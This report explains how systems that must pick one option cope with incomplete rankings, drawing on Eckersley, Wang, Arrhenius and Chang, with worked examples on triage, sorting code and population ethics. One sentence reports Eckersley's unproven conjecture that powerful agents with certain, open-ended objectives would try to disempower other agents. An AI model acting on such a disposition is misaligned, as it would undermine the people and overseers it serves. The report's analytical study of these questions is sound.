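# Acting on incomplete preferences: how medical decision support, autonomous weapons and rule-based bureaucracies pick one option when no option is best

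## What an incomplete ranking is, and why a forced choice from it is a problem

A ranking of options is incomplete when, for at least one pair, neither option is better than the other and the two are not equally good. Such gaps are common when people judge options by several standards at once. One treatment may give a patient a better chance of surviving while another leaves survivors in better condition, and a doctor who knows all the figures may still rank neither above the other. Often the doctor can delay the decision to gather more facts or ask a colleague. A computer program that must return one treatment, or an official who must grant or refuse an application today, faces a *forced choice* and must pick exactly one option, whether or not any is best. The economist Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, called this "decisional inescapability", since people may have to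 choose before they have finished judging.

The computer scientist Eckersley (2019) claims in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that this is a practical problem for medical decision support, autonomous weapons and rigidly rule-based bureaucracies. He bases the claim on theorems in ethics about conflicting values and doesn't work through a decision in any of the three settings.

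### How two options can compare

The basic relation is "at least as good as". Write x ≥ y when x is at least as good as y. For any pair there are four possibilities:

- x ≥ y holds and y ≥ x does not. Then x is better.
- y ≥ x holds and x ≥ y does not. Then y is better.
- Both hold. The options are exactly equal, and someone choosing between them is *indifferent*.
- Neither holds. The options are *incomparable*.

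The relation is *transitive* if x ≥ z holds whenever x ≥ y and y ≥ z do. It is *complete* if no two options are incomparable. A *complete ordering* is both transitive and complete, while a *partial ordering* is transitive but may leave some pairs incomparable. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) uses "incommensurable" where this report uses "incomparable".

Suppose a hospital's program scores each treatment from 0 to 10 on survival and on later function (how well the patient can live afterwards). On each scale, 0 is the worst result among the treatments doctors would consider and 10 is the best, so a 0 for survival means a poor chance, not certain death. One treatment is better than another only if it scores at least as high on both criteria and higher on at least one. Three treatments are available.

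| Treatment | Survival | Later function |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| A-minus | 9 | 0 |

A is better than A-minus because it matches A-minus on function and is a point ahead on survival. B is incomparable with both. B and A-minus are not equal, because if they were, A would be better than B, just as it is better than A-minus. Unlike equality, incomparability doesn't carry over from pair to pair. A-minus is incomparable with B, and B with A, yet A is better than A-minus.

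Wang stresses that incomparability holds between options, not between the objectives behind them. Survival and function are different kinds of thing, but a treatment scoring (10, 10) would still beat all three.

The hospital's rule is also so strict that it leaves some pairs unranked that almost anyone would rank. It treats (10, 9) and (0, 10) as incomparable, although (10, 9) gives up only one point of function for ten points of survival. Wang gives a more extreme example, in which a method that ranks one option above another only when it is superior on every count cannot rank preventing the Holocaust above having a piece of cake. So a program may leave a pair unranked because its rule is crude, or because the pair involves a conflict that a careful person would find just as hard.

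### Best options and undominated options

An option is *best* if it is at least as good as every other available option. It is *undominated* if no other available option is better. (Economists also call these "optimal" and "maximal", respectively.) In a complete ranking, the two are the same, because an option must be at least as good as every other option if none is better.

In a partial ordering, an option can be undominated, meaning that no other option is better, without being best. Treatment A is not best because it is not at least as good as B. B is not best because it is not at least as good as A, and A-minus is not best because A is better. The hospital therefore has two undominated treatments, A and B, but no best one. Sen argued that choosing an undominated option is still a form of maximising, even when no option is best.

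If the list of options is finite and the ranking is transitive, at least one option is undominated, meaning that no other option is better. A search can find one by starting at any option and moving to a better one until there is none. Transitivity prevents the search from returning to an earlier option, so on a finite list it must stop. Here a search that starts at A-minus ends at A, and a search that starts at B stays there. The ranking therefore rules out A-minus but doesn't settle the choice between A and B.

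### Whether a gap is a defect of reason

Much economic theory assumes that a rational person's preferences are complete. Completeness is one of the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's utility theory, in which each option receives a number and a rational person picks the gamble with the highest expected number. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) built a parallel theory without this axiom. He thought it was perhaps the most questionable one. Like the others, it is inaccurate as a description of how people behave, but he found it hard to accept even as a standard for how they should behave.

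Philosophers usually give the example of a student of Jean-Paul Sartre who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. Wang argues that even if the student could predict exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how his mother would suffer, he could still reasonably rank neither option above the other, and that neither bad reasoning nor missing facts would explain this. Some economists, however, classify incomplete preferences as "bounded rationality", which suggests a limitation of the chooser. A minority of philosophers hold that one option is always better or the two are equal, and that people in hard cases just don't know which of these is true.

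For someone building a system, the disagreement matters mainly for choosing a remedy. Better information may close a gap caused by ignorance, but a more accurate survival estimate will not close one caused by a conflict of values. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, make the same distinction about the people whose judgments train machine learning systems. A person may decline to rank two behaviours because the question was ambiguous or the data incomplete, or because speed and safety do conflict. They read Aumann as holding that forcing an answer in such a case violates the person's rationality.

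Some ways of acting on an incomplete ranking are still unreasonable. Choosing A-minus when A is available is a mistake on any of these views, and a series of choices that are each defensible alone may still end badly.

### What ordinary software does with the gap

Eckersley writes that when a partial ordering doesn't rank two options against each other, the agent is "left torn and unable to act". Ordinary software tends to return a result anyway, usually without showing that the options were unranked.

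Sorting is the simplest case. According to *Sorting Techniques*, the official Python guide by Dalke and Hettinger, the programming language's sorting routines compare items with "<" and keep items with equal keys in their original order. The routines treat two items as equal if neither comes before the other, so they handle an incomparable pair like a tie. For Python's sets, "<" means "is contained in", so many pairs are incomparable. In *Stable sort and partial order*, an exchange on a Python developers' mailing list, one participant sorts two sets, neither of which contains the other, then swaps them and sorts again. Both times they come out in the order they went in.

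With three items the result can be worse than a coin toss, because it can misplace two items that do have a correct order. In the forum thread *Helping people with "broken" sorting*, Python developers discuss sorting the list {1, 2}, {3}, {1}. Since {1, 2} contains {1}, a correct sort should put {1} ahead of {1, 2}. But Python's routine compares only neighbouring items, finds neither pair out of order, and leaves the list unchanged.

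The hospital's treatments have the same structure. Suppose the program has to sort them with better treatments first, and they arrive in the order A-minus, B, A. B is not better than A-minus, and A is not better than B, so the program leaves the list in that order without ever comparing A with A-minus. If it then takes the first item, it returns A-minus, the only treatment that the ranking rules out.

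The sorting routine was never meant for such data, so this is not a bug. Tim Peters, a Python developer quoted in D'Aprano (2020), says that if the items are totally orderable, the sort is guaranteed to return the one arrangement that fits the ordering and keeps tied items in their original order, and that otherwise it is guaranteed to return only "some" permutation of the input. A new release of the language may change which permutation it returns.

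Python's max() function, which returns a single largest item, is safer. It goes through the list once, keeping the first item and replacing it only when a later one is better. If the ranking is transitive, max() can't end on a dominated option, because any option better than the final one would also be better than every item kept earlier, and would have replaced whichever item max() was keeping when it reached that option. So max() never returns A-minus here. But it returns A from the list A, B and B from the list B, A. This fits the behaviour described in *Document 'stability' of builtin min() and max()*, a proposal on the Python bug tracker, in which max() returns the first of several items with equal keys.

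The other common method turns the scores into a single number. The program multiplies survival by a weight w, multiplies function by 1 − w, and adds the results.

| Weight on survival | A | B | A-minus | Resulting order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 3.6 | B, A, A-minus |
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.5 | A and B tie, A-minus last |
| 0.51 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 4.59 | A, B, A-minus |
| 0.60 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 5.4 | A, A-minus, B |

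Every row keeps the original ranking of A above A-minus, but also includes comparisons that the original ranking did not. A ranks above B when w is above one half and below B when w is below one half. Once w passes 10/19, or about 0.526, even A-minus ranks above B. A designer who just adds up the scores has chosen equal weights. One who rescales survival from 0 to 100 and leaves function at 0 to 10 has made survival count ten times as much, perhaps without noticing.

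Wang describes this practice in self-driving cars, where the planning software picks, at every time step, the trajectory that scores best on a single weighted sum of safety, comfort, progress, lane-centring and energy efficiency. Engineers use test scenarios to find weights that work reliably across driving conditions. According to Wang, nobody claims that the weights express a defensible ethical judgment about how to distribute risk.

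Learning the ranking from people does not by itself remove the problem. In preference-based reinforcement learning, a person compares pairs of behaviours and the system fits a reward, a single number for how good each behaviour is. Drago and colleagues report that a common workaround is to discard any pair the person declines to rank. The fitted reward then ranks every pair, including pairs like those the person declined to rank.

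### Arbitrary choices and unsafe choices

A forced choice can go wrong in two ways. It is *arbitrary* if it is decided by something that is not a reason to choose that option, such as list order or a weight that nobody has defended. It is *unsafe* if it exposes someone to serious or irreversible harm that the ranking gave no reason to accept. The two problems often occur together, but A and B show that either can occur alone.

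Suppose the patient can start on A or B on Monday and switch on Tuesday without losing anything. If the program returns A because A comes first in the alphabet, the choice is arbitrary but, in this case, not unsafe.

Suppose that the treatment is irreversible and that B's low survival score means a serious risk of death. B is also much cheaper, and the hospital has published and defended a rule that cost decides between undominated treatments, so the program returns B. The choice is not arbitrary, because cost is a real reason for choosing B. It is still unsafe, because neither the ranking nor the cost rule supports accepting a greater risk of death in return for better function.

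An arbitrary choice is often harmless. Wang compares the student's dilemma with choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona for a holiday. Both choices may be hard in the same formal sense, but tossing a coin is appropriate for the holiday and seems inappropriate for the student's dilemma. Repetition can make arbitrary choices harmful. A person tossing a coin for each patient would send about half of them to A, while a program that picks the first option on an alphabetical list sends all of them there. A hospital may run that program for years without anyone having decided that survival should always take priority.

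Choosing more carefully doesn't always make the choice safe. If A's low function score means permanent and severe disability, and B's low survival score means a serious risk of death, then both are unsafe in the sense defined. A better-argued tie-break would remove the arbitrariness, but the chosen treatment would still be unsafe. The remaining options are to find another treatment, make one of the two reversible, or stop requiring the program to choose.

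## Why conflicting values can rule out a complete ranking

A designer can close the gap between the hospital's two treatments by choosing a weight. But Eckersley argues that in some high-stakes decisions every way of closing the gaps is objectionable, because any complete ordering breaks a principle that most people hold firmly. His evidence comes from population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different numbers of people live at different levels of welfare. Its best-known puzzle is what Derek Parfit called the *Repugnant Conclusion*, the claim that for any population of people with excellent lives, some much larger population of people whose lives are barely worth living is better. Gustaf Arrhenius has proved several *impossibility theorems* around this puzzle. In each, he takes a few conditions that seem hard to reject and proves that no ranking of populations satisfies all of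 them.

### Four conditions that form a cycle

Eckersley discusses a theorem with six conditions, from Arrhenius's *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (2000), and a simpler one with four. *Welfare* here means how good a life is for the person living it, and a life with zero welfare is neither good nor bad for that person. All four conditions of the simpler theorem assume that other things are equal.

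- *Quality.* At least one population in which everyone has an equally excellent life is at least as good as any population, however large, of lives barely worth living.
- *Inequality Aversion.* Take a group of well-off people, a low welfare level and a level in between. For some larger number of people at the low level, it would be at least as good if everyone in both groups had the level in between.
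- *Egalitarian Dominance.* Suppose two populations are the same size and the first is perfectly equal. If everyone in the first is better off than everyone in the second, the first is better.
- *Dominance Addition.* Making the existing people better off while adding people whose lives are worth living doesn't make the outcome worse.

Thomas's *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* gives a compact proof that the four conflict. The proof is easier to follow with numbers, so let 100 be an excellent life and 1, 2 and 3 be lives barely worth living.

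| Population | Who lives in it |
|---|---|
| P1 | 1,000 people at 100 |
| P2 | 1,000 people at 101 and 99,000 people at 1 |
| P3 | 100,000 people at 2 |
| P4 | 100,000 people at 3 |

P2 is at least as good as P1 by Dominance Addition, since the first 1,000 people gain a point and the 99,000 added people have lives worth living. P3 is at least as good as P2 by Inequality Aversion, and P4 is better than P3 by Egalitarian Dominance. By transitivity, P4 is better than P1. But Quality requires P1 to be at least as good as P4, so no transitive ranking can satisfy all four conditions.

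The argument doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Inequality Aversion guarantees only that some number of badly-off people is large enough. The example uses 99,000, at which total welfare in P3 equals that in P2, but a reader who would accept the trade only at a larger number can substitute one. Similarly, Quality guarantees only that some excellent population exists, and the example assumes that P1 is one.

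Every complete ordering therefore breaks at least one of the four conditions. Here are four simple rules, each of which breaks exactly one.

| Rule | Order, best first | Condition it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total welfare | P4, then P2 and P3 tied, then P1 | Quality |
| Highest average welfare | P1, P4, then P2 and P3 tied | Dominance Addition |
| Highest welfare of the best-off person | P2, P1, P4, P3 | Inequality Aversion |
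| All populations equally good | All tied | Egalitarian Dominance |

Better measurement would not help, because the example already assumes that everyone's welfare is known exactly. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, makes this point about a related theorem, which holds even with complete information about people's welfare.

### Eckersley's five responses

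One of the five responses Eckersley considers is that present systems change the world too little for such conflicts to arise. He agrees that the stakes are lower today, but thinks the same tensions already affect decisions by bureaucracies and decision support systems.

Another option is to let a system learn its objective from people. Eckersley thinks this may be prudent, but a system that learns a single score for each outcome still ranks every pair. The people training it may also hold all four principles. If so, their comparisons of P1 with P2, P2 with P3, P3 with P4 and P4 with P1 may form the cycle, and no set of scores can fit all four answers.

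A designer might instead look for a better trade-off between total welfare, average welfare and the avoidance of suffering, which Eckersley calls "theory normalization". He objects that a fixed exchange rate between a total and an average makes little sense. Suppose a formula adds average welfare to total welfare divided by 8 billion. With 8 billion people, the two count equally. With 800 billion people at the same average, the total counts 100 times as much as the average, so the average hardly affects the result.

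More elaborate formulas have other problems. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed multiplying average welfare by a factor that grows more and more slowly as the population grows. Arrhenius tests a version in which the first person adds 1 to the factor and each extra person adds 0.9 times as much as the one before. In his example, the population starts as one person with welfare of 100. Adding two people at +1 gives an average of 34 and a factor of 2.71, for a score of about 92. Adding one person at −1 instead gives an average of 49.5 and a factor of 1.9, for a score of about 94. The formula therefore ranks adding one life that is worse than nothing above adding two lives that are worth living, a result Arrhenius calls the Sadistic Conclusion.

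The fourth response is to accept one of the unwelcome conclusions. Eckersley thinks it is irresponsible, for now, to build any of them into a system, because philosophers are so uncertain about which one to accept and there is no political agreement on the choice.

He prefers to build the uncertainty into the objective, either as a partial ordering or as probabilities over several complete orderings. Like Drago and colleagues, he thinks a human supervisor who declines to choose between two outcomes is sometimes torn between conflicting aims. He concludes that machine learning researchers should not give high-stakes systems a complete ordering as their objective, and compares doing so to a "type error", the programming mistake of using the wrong kind of data.

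Eckersley also conjectures, without proof, that powerful agents with fully certain, open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower other agents, and that powerful agents with uncertain objectives will not, unless the other agents probably threaten a wide range of objectives.

### Why one gap is not enough

Suppose a designer keeps Dominance Addition, Inequality Aversion and Egalitarian Dominance, and hopes to avoid the conflict by leaving P1 and P4 incomparable. This doesn't work, because those three conditions together still imply that P4 is better than P1, which violates Quality.

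The same thing happens in a cycle of any length. In a cycle of options x₁ to xₙ, the constraints require each option to be at least as good as the one before it, and x₁ to be at least as good as xₙ. At least one constraint also requires "better", as Egalitarian Dominance does. (Eckersley's notation leaves this out, but without it a ranking could satisfy the whole cycle by treating all the options as equal.) If exactly one pair in the cycle is incomparable and every other constraint holds, we can number the options so that this pair is xₙ and x₁. Then xₙ ≥ xₙ₋₁, and so on down to x₁, so xₙ ≥ x₁ by transitivity. This contradicts the assumption that the pair is incomparable.

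So if a partial ordering never ranks a pair against its constraint, it must leave at least two of the pairs in the cycle incomparable. This is Eckersley's first theorem. When a constraint's two options are incomparable, he calls this "uncertain satisfaction" of the constraint.

### What two gaps do to the rest of the ranking

Two gaps are also enough, but they bring others with them. The following derivation builds on Eckersley's theorem and is not in his paper.

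Cutting the cycle at exactly two links leaves two chains, U with k options and V with n − k. The cut links are between the top of U and the bottom of V, and between the top of V and the bottom of U.

Suppose some option v in V were at least as good as some option u in U. The top of V is at least as good as v, and u is at least as good as the bottom of U, so by transitivity the top of V would be at least as good as the bottom of U. But those two options are incomparable, so this is impossible. The same argument with U and V exchanged shows that no option in U is at least as good as any option in V. Every option in U is therefore incomparable with every option in V, which makes k(n − k) unranked pairs.

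Cutting two links leaves two chains. With four options, this leaves three or four of the six pairs unranked. With six options, it leaves five, eight or nine of the 15 pairs unranked. The top option of each chain is undominated, because nothing in its own chain is better and it is incomparable with everything in the other chain.

The next table shows the three ways of cutting the population example while keeping Egalitarian Dominance, assuming that neither chain has a tie at the top.

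| Conditions cut | Chains, worst to best | Unranked pairs | Undominated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance Addition and Quality | P1 alone; P2, P3, P4 | 3 | P1 and P4 |
| Inequality Aversion and Quality | P1, P2; P3, P4 | 4 | P2 and P4 |
| Dominance Addition and Inequality Aversion | P2 alone; P3, P4, P1 | 3 | P1 and P2 |

Eckersley's theorem gives the minimum number of cuts but not where to make them, and their location determines which options a program may output. For example, P4 is undominated in the first two rows but ruled out in the third. A designer who cuts two links without justifying which two has made an arbitrary choice before the program handles its first case.

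### How much doubt the probabilities must contain

Eckersley's other model assigns probabilities to complete orderings. A system might assign a 70% probability to one outcome being better than another and 30% to the reverse. The model suits someone who thinks a correct complete ordering exists but nobody knows which one it is. It also allows more flexible rules for acting, such as choosing at random among options that are likely enough to be best.

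His second theorem is that if n constraints form a cycle, at least one of them has a violation probability of 1/n or more. Every complete ordering violates at least one of the n constraints, so if an ordering is drawn at random using the system's own probabilities, the expected number of violations is at least 1. That expected number is the sum of the n violation probabilities, so the largest of them must be at least 1/n.

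The bound is 1/4 for the four-condition theorem and 1/6 for a cycle of six. Eckersley reaches the same result with a longer argument, in which he adds up the probabilities of the steps in a chain to limit the probability of a comparison between its ends. In the workshop version, he numbers the constraints from zero, so a cycle has n + 1 steps and the bound is 1/(n + 1).

A system can reach the bound exactly by giving probability 1/4 to each of the four rules in the earlier table (total, average, best-off and all equal), so that it violates each condition with probability 1/4. It can also lower the probability of violating one condition by raising the probability of violating another. For example, a system certain of the total-welfare rule violates Quality with probability 1 and the other conditions with probability 0.

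Reviewers can use the theorem to check a trained model. Suppose the model assigns 90% confidence to P2 being at least as good as P1, and to each of the other three links. The violation probabilities are then 0.1 each and add up to 0.4, when they should add up to at least 1. Eckersley notes that a model can produce such numbers in practice, but they are not probabilities over any set of orderings, and the model's preferences would contradict each other.

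### What a gap leaves unsatisfied

Quality requires P1 to be at least as good as P4. A partial ordering can avoid ranking P4 above P1 by leaving the two incomparable, but it still violates Quality, because P1 is then not at least as good as P4.

*An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions* (Arrhenius, 1999) allows populations to be incomparable and still derives a contradiction from five conditions. Arrhenius's 2011 theorem also applies to rankings that are "not necessarily complete". Switching to a partial ordering therefore doesn't avoid these theorems. In the four-condition case, a complete ordering can satisfy three conditions and contradict the fourth, while a partial ordering with two gaps contradicts none but may satisfy only two. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to contradict a principle than to leave it unfulfilled,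 which Eckersley's theorems don't settle.

Dominance Addition is a partial exception because it requires only that the larger population is not worse. If P1 and P2 are incomparable, P2 is not worse than P1, so the condition holds. Thomas points out that Arrhenius usually states the condition in this weak form and that the conflict survives. Inequality Aversion and Egalitarian Dominance make P4 better than P2. If P1 is at least as good as P4, as Quality requires, then P1 is better than P2, which Dominance Addition rules out. A designer can leave P1 and P2 unranked without violating any condition, but avoiding the cycle requires leaving a second pair unranked, which violates a condition.

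Arrhenius (2004), in *The paradoxes of future generations and normative theory*, asks whether the paradoxes disappear when they concern what people ought to do instead of which outcome is better. In his 2011 chapter, he reports that they do not. He can restate the conditions as claims about what one ought to choose, without assuming that any ranking is transitive, and they then lead to a situation where every available action is forbidden.

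*Population Paradoxes without Transitivity* (Arrhenius, 2022) discusses the common view that an action is right only if its outcome is at least as good as that of every alternative. This view permits only best options, so it forbids every option when a partial ordering has no best one. Permitting any undominated option, meaning one that no alternative is better than, solves this problem but doesn't avoid the restated theorem, whose conditions apply directly to choices.

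Arrhenius doubts that such dilemmas are real, because he thinks it should always be at least logically possible to avoid doing wrong. He also considers the view that no action is right or wrong in these cases, but objects that a theory which gives no guidance may be unsatisfactory. That objection is decisive for a program that has to choose.

### Triage, targeting and benefits

Eckersley thinks that theorems about population size apply to hospitals, weapons and welfare offices, though this isn't obvious. He says that a system allocating doctors' time, laboratory tests and money has to trade off the length and quality of many people's lives, and their fertility, while a weapon may have to weigh the lives of civilians and combatants on both sides. He also says that the theorems apply to the quality-adjusted life year, which Britain's National Health Service uses to value treatments by the years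 of life they add and how good those years are.

He argues that even such small decisions can violate principles people want respected. Asking people for feedback helps, but people overlook principles too, and a series of their decisions can lead to a bad outcome, especially when they rarely question the tool's recommendations.

Eckersley doesn't show that the options in a real decision form a cycle, and in many cases they clearly don't. A doctor with one intensive-care bed and two patients isn't comparing a thousand excellent lives with a hundred thousand poor ones. A weapon choosing between targets has no option that adds people whose lives are barely worth living. The theorems are at most an analogy for these decisions, so the argument for leaving the ranking incomplete has to rest on the conflict between the values involved.

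Decisions about large health budgets are closer to the cases in Eckersley's paper. The four-step cycle can be rebuilt with a fixed population, though this too goes beyond the paper. Suppose a health authority is choosing among four programmes, P1 to P4, for the same 100,000 patients, and the numbers measure how much each patient gains. Under P1, 1,000 patients gain 100 and the other 99,000 gain nothing. Under P2, the first group gains 101 and everyone else gains 1. Under P3 all the patients gain 2, and under P4 they all gain 3. A health authority that accepts all four principles still ranks the programmes in a cycle, even though none of them adds people to the population.

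In this version, P2 is better than P1 for every patient, and P4 is better than P3 for every patient, so it would be perverse to leave either pair unranked. The two unranked pairs must then be those covered by Inequality Aversion and Quality, which leaves P2 and P4 undominated. The authority is torn between giving a few patients large benefits and the rest very little, and giving everyone a small benefit.

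Some planners would reject Inequality Aversion here, because it lets 1,000 patients lose 99 units each so that 99,000 can gain one each. Thomas explains that rejecting it is harder than it looks, because a high welfare level is separated from a low one by a finite number of small steps, each worth about as much as eating a gram of chocolate. Since no single step marks the difference, it is difficult to hold that losses near the top matter in a wholly different way from gains near the bottom.

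The way small steps add up also gives some support to Eckersley's point about series of decisions. Arrhenius's first theorem, in Thomas's version, assumes that enough extra people can make up for a slight fall in welfare. An agency might pay 1,000 claimants 100 units each. At each review, officials cut the payment by one unit and admit enough new claimants to keep total spending about the same. After 98 reviews, 50,000 people receive two units each. Each cut is slight, but a transitive ranking that approves every step must also approve the whole change.

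Arrhenius notes that impossibility results also arise with a fixed population when nobody can compare one person's welfare with another's. For example, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no satisfactory voting method combines individual rankings into one for society. Eckersley sets Arrow's theorem aside because its assumptions may not hold for AI systems, but he also cites newer impossibility results about fairness in automated decisions. These may be more relevant to an official deciding claims than any theorem about future people.

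### Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion

Some philosophers think Quality is the mistaken condition. If the Repugnant Conclusion is true, Quality is false, and ranking populations by total welfare gives a complete ranking that satisfies the other three conditions. Eckersley cites Michael Huemer as a defender of this view. Carlson similarly argues in *Mere Addition and Two Trilemmas of Population Ethics* that one of the three unappealing answers to Parfit's original paradox is less unappealing than Parfit and others have claimed. In a forum discussion of Thornley's *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology* (2021), Dean Spears urged researchers to stop writing as if a satisfactory theory had to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Thornley, whose impossibility theorem doesn't assume completeness, agreed.

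Arrhenius replies that ranking by total welfare also has a worse implication, which he calls the *Very Repugnant Conclusion*. Compare 1,000 people with welfare of 100 each to a population in which 1,000 people suffer terribly, at −100, and another 100,000 have lives at 3. The totals are 100,000 and 200,000, so the second population ranks as better. People who accept the Repugnant Conclusion may still reject this one, perhaps because they give suffering more weight than happiness. Arrhenius's 2011 theorem is meant to apply to them too, by replacing Quality with a weaker condition. Thomas found a mistake in the proof and could repair it only for a slightly weaker conclusion, which he considers nearly as repugnant.

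Eckersley's objection to accepting a disputed principle also applies to his own proposal. If it is irresponsible to build in the Repugnant Conclusion without political agreement, it is also irresponsible to choose which two comparisons to leave open, because people disagree about that too. The total-welfare rule at least has a known flaw that a reviewer can look up and argue about. A partial ordering postpones the argument until the program has to act. If the program leaves P1 and P4 unranked but outputs P4 whenever the two come up, it treats people in those cases exactly as the total-welfare rule would.

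## Testing whether two options are incomparable

A program may fail to rank two options only because its rule is crude, as the hospital's rule is for (10, 9) and (0, 10). A designer who finds such a pair should first ask the people whose judgment the program should follow to rank it. If they rank it easily, the program needs a better rule. If they also decline to rank it, the designer needs to find out why, because missing facts, indifference, vague standards and a conflict of values call for different remedies.

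### The small-improvement test

If two options are exactly equal, any improvement to one makes it better than the other. So if a doctor ranks neither of two treatments above the other, and still ranks neither higher after one is slightly improved, she did not regard them as equal. Chang (2017) sets out this argument in *Hard Choices* and credits the earliest version she knows of to the philosopher Ronald de Sousa in 1974.

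The hospital's three treatments already contain a test, because A is a slightly improved version of A-minus.

1. Fix what the comparison is about, such as which treatment is better for this patient, counting only survival and later function.
2. Ask the doctor to compare A-minus with B. Suppose she ranks neither above the other.
3. Ask her to compare A with A-minus. She should say that A is better. If the difference is too small for her to notice, use a bigger one.
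4. Ask her to compare A with B.

If she still ranks neither A-minus nor B above the other at step 4, her answers rule out that the two are equal. They also rule out that A and B are equal, because if they were, B would be better than A-minus.

If she ranks A above B at step 4, the test is inconclusive. A-minus and B may have been equal, or they may have been incomparable and the extra point of survival was enough to make A better. Repeating the test with a smaller improvement can help distinguish the two cases.

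Step 1 matters because an improvement can be irrelevant to the comparison. Free parking might make A more attractive, but it doesn't make A a better treatment in the respects the doctor is comparing. Chang warns that some people who use the argument add a dollar or a beach holiday to one option without checking whether the addition is relevant to the comparison.

### Four explanations and their remedies

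| Explanation | How to check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing facts | Ask again with exact figures | Collect the facts |
| Indifference | Improve one option slightly | Use any convenient tie-break |
| Vague standard | Ask again with a sharper definition of "better" | Adopt a definition openly |
| Incomparability or parity | See whether the gap survives the other checks | Use a defended rule for choosing, or involve a person |

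To test whether a choice is hard only because facts are missing, *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman, 2021) suggests asking whether it would still be hard with perfect knowledge of everything relevant. A choice between two investments usually would not be, since anyone who knew that one would return twice as much would buy it. A designer can approximate this test by telling the doctor to assume that the survival and function figures are exact. If she then ranks the treatments, the hospital needs better estimates.

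Exact figures don't remove every kind of ignorance. Goodman also describes a donor who can't choose between Save the Children and Greenpeace because he is unsure which cause matters more. Time to think might help him even if more data about the charities doesn't.

The philosopher John Broome explains many hard comparisons by vagueness. Just as no exact height separates tall people from everyone else, perhaps no exact amount of later function is just enough to outweigh a point of survival. The small-improvement test can't detect this vagueness, because adding a point of survival may leave the comparison within the same vague range. A designer can offer a sharper standard, such as expected years of independent living, and ask the doctor whether it captures what she meant. If she says that it just favors one value over another, vagueness was probably not the whole problem.

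Chang rejects the vagueness explanation. She argues that if it were indeterminate what someone should do, settling the matter arbitrarily would always be rational, which fails to explain why such choices are hard. Her argument will not persuade someone who thinks that drawing an arbitrary line is sometimes reasonable, as legislators do when they set a voting age. But it is a reason not to assume that more precise wording would close every gap.

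Philosophers also disagree about how to interpret the cases that remain once they have ruled out the other explanations. Joseph Raz used the small-improvement argument to conclude that some options are incomparable. Chang thinks they can be compared but are *on a par*, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. She points out that options don't need a common unit to be comparable. A lifetime achievement clearly adds more to someone's well-being than a slice of apple pie, even though no unit measures what both add.

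The disagreement affects how a person may choose. On Chang's view, as Goodman explains it, someone whose options are on a par can create a new reason by committing herself to a feature of one of them. But both views predict the same answers to the small-improvement test, so a designer can record the pair the same way under either view.

### The objection that one option is better after all

*Epistemicists* think that the options in hard cases have a true ranking that people don't know. On their view, the test shows only that the doctor can't tell whether A is better than B, so it is a mistake to infer that A is not better.

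*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes a person who has a complete ranking but can't distinguish options whose values are too close. Such a person can give answers that seem to show the options are incomparable. Suppose the true values of A, B and A-minus are 5.2, 5.0 and 4.7, and a doctor misses any difference of 0.4 or less. She notices that A is better than A-minus, because they differ by 0.5, but she can't rank either against B, because those differences are only 0.2 and 0.3.

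A larger improvement makes this explanation less likely. If B is within 0.4 of both A and A-minus, those two can't be more than 0.8 apart. So if they are more than 0.8 apart and the doctor still ranks neither against B, her answers can't be explained by a fixed limit of 0.4 on the differences she can detect. An epistemicist can reply that the limit isn't fixed, because weighing survival against function is harder than comparing two survival scores.

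Chang's answer begins with cases in which the chooser is the authority. Someone who tastes apple pie and lemon sorbet may find neither tastier, even after adding whipped cream to the pie. If the only question is which tastes better to her now, it is hard to see what fact she is missing. The same can happen when a patient judges whether a week of severe pain or a year of moderate headaches hurts more.

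For other choices, Chang argues that people need practical certainty rather than knowledge. A commuter who doesn't strictly know that he turned off the kitchen lights can still be certain enough of it to keep going to work. In the same way, someone can be certain enough that neither option is better and that the two are not equal.

This reply is weakest in high-stakes cases, where a designer most needs it. Chang accepts that practical certainty is harder to reach when the stakes are higher, and a doctor has no special authority over what is better for a patient. The patient may have that authority on questions of pain, but not on survival rates. So two high-stakes options that still seem incomparable after the test may have a ranking that no one has found. That possibility is a reason to keep investigating, but not to enter an invented ranking in the data.

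### Why weighted sums and Pareto fronts hide the gap

A weighted sum can never produce the answers that indicate incomparability. With equal weights, A and B tie, but replacing A with the slightly worse A-minus breaks the tie, just as it would for someone indifferent between A and B.

A *Pareto front* avoids this by using a rule like the hospital's to list every undominated option. It therefore shares that rule's flaw of not distinguishing a trivial sacrifice, as between (10, 9) and (0, 10), from a grave one, as between A and B.

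A Pareto front doesn't show whether two options are equally good or incomparable. Wang gives the example of a shopper choosing between two bundles, one with three apples and four oranges and the other with one apple and seven oranges. Both bundles are on the front because each has more of one fruit. One shopper may be indifferent between them while another is unable to rank them, but the front is the same for both shoppers.

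Measures of a model's uncertainty have a similar flaw. A program that gives two actions a 50% probability each may lack information, or the actions may be equally good. Wang concludes that an even split doesn't identify a hard choice. Asking a language model whether a choice is hard doesn't establish that it is, because the answer may only reproduce how people usually talk about such choices.

Wang calls this the Identification Problem: AI agents designed as optimisers can't recognise incomparable options. He derives three alignment problems from it.

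The *blockage problem* is that designers can't align an agent that uses a single weighting with values that have no exact exchange rate. Suppose all the experts are certain that several weightings of fairness and efficiency are acceptable and that no single one is correct. An agent with a single weighting can't represent this view.

The *untrustworthiness problem* is that people may distrust an agent that never finds a choice hard, much as they would distrust Sartre's student if he had felt no conflict between staying with his mother and going to war.

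The *unreliability problem* arises when inferring preferences from choices. Someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona may prefer Lisbon, may have picked arbitrarily, or may have formed a preference only after deliberating, and the recorded choice is the same in all three cases.

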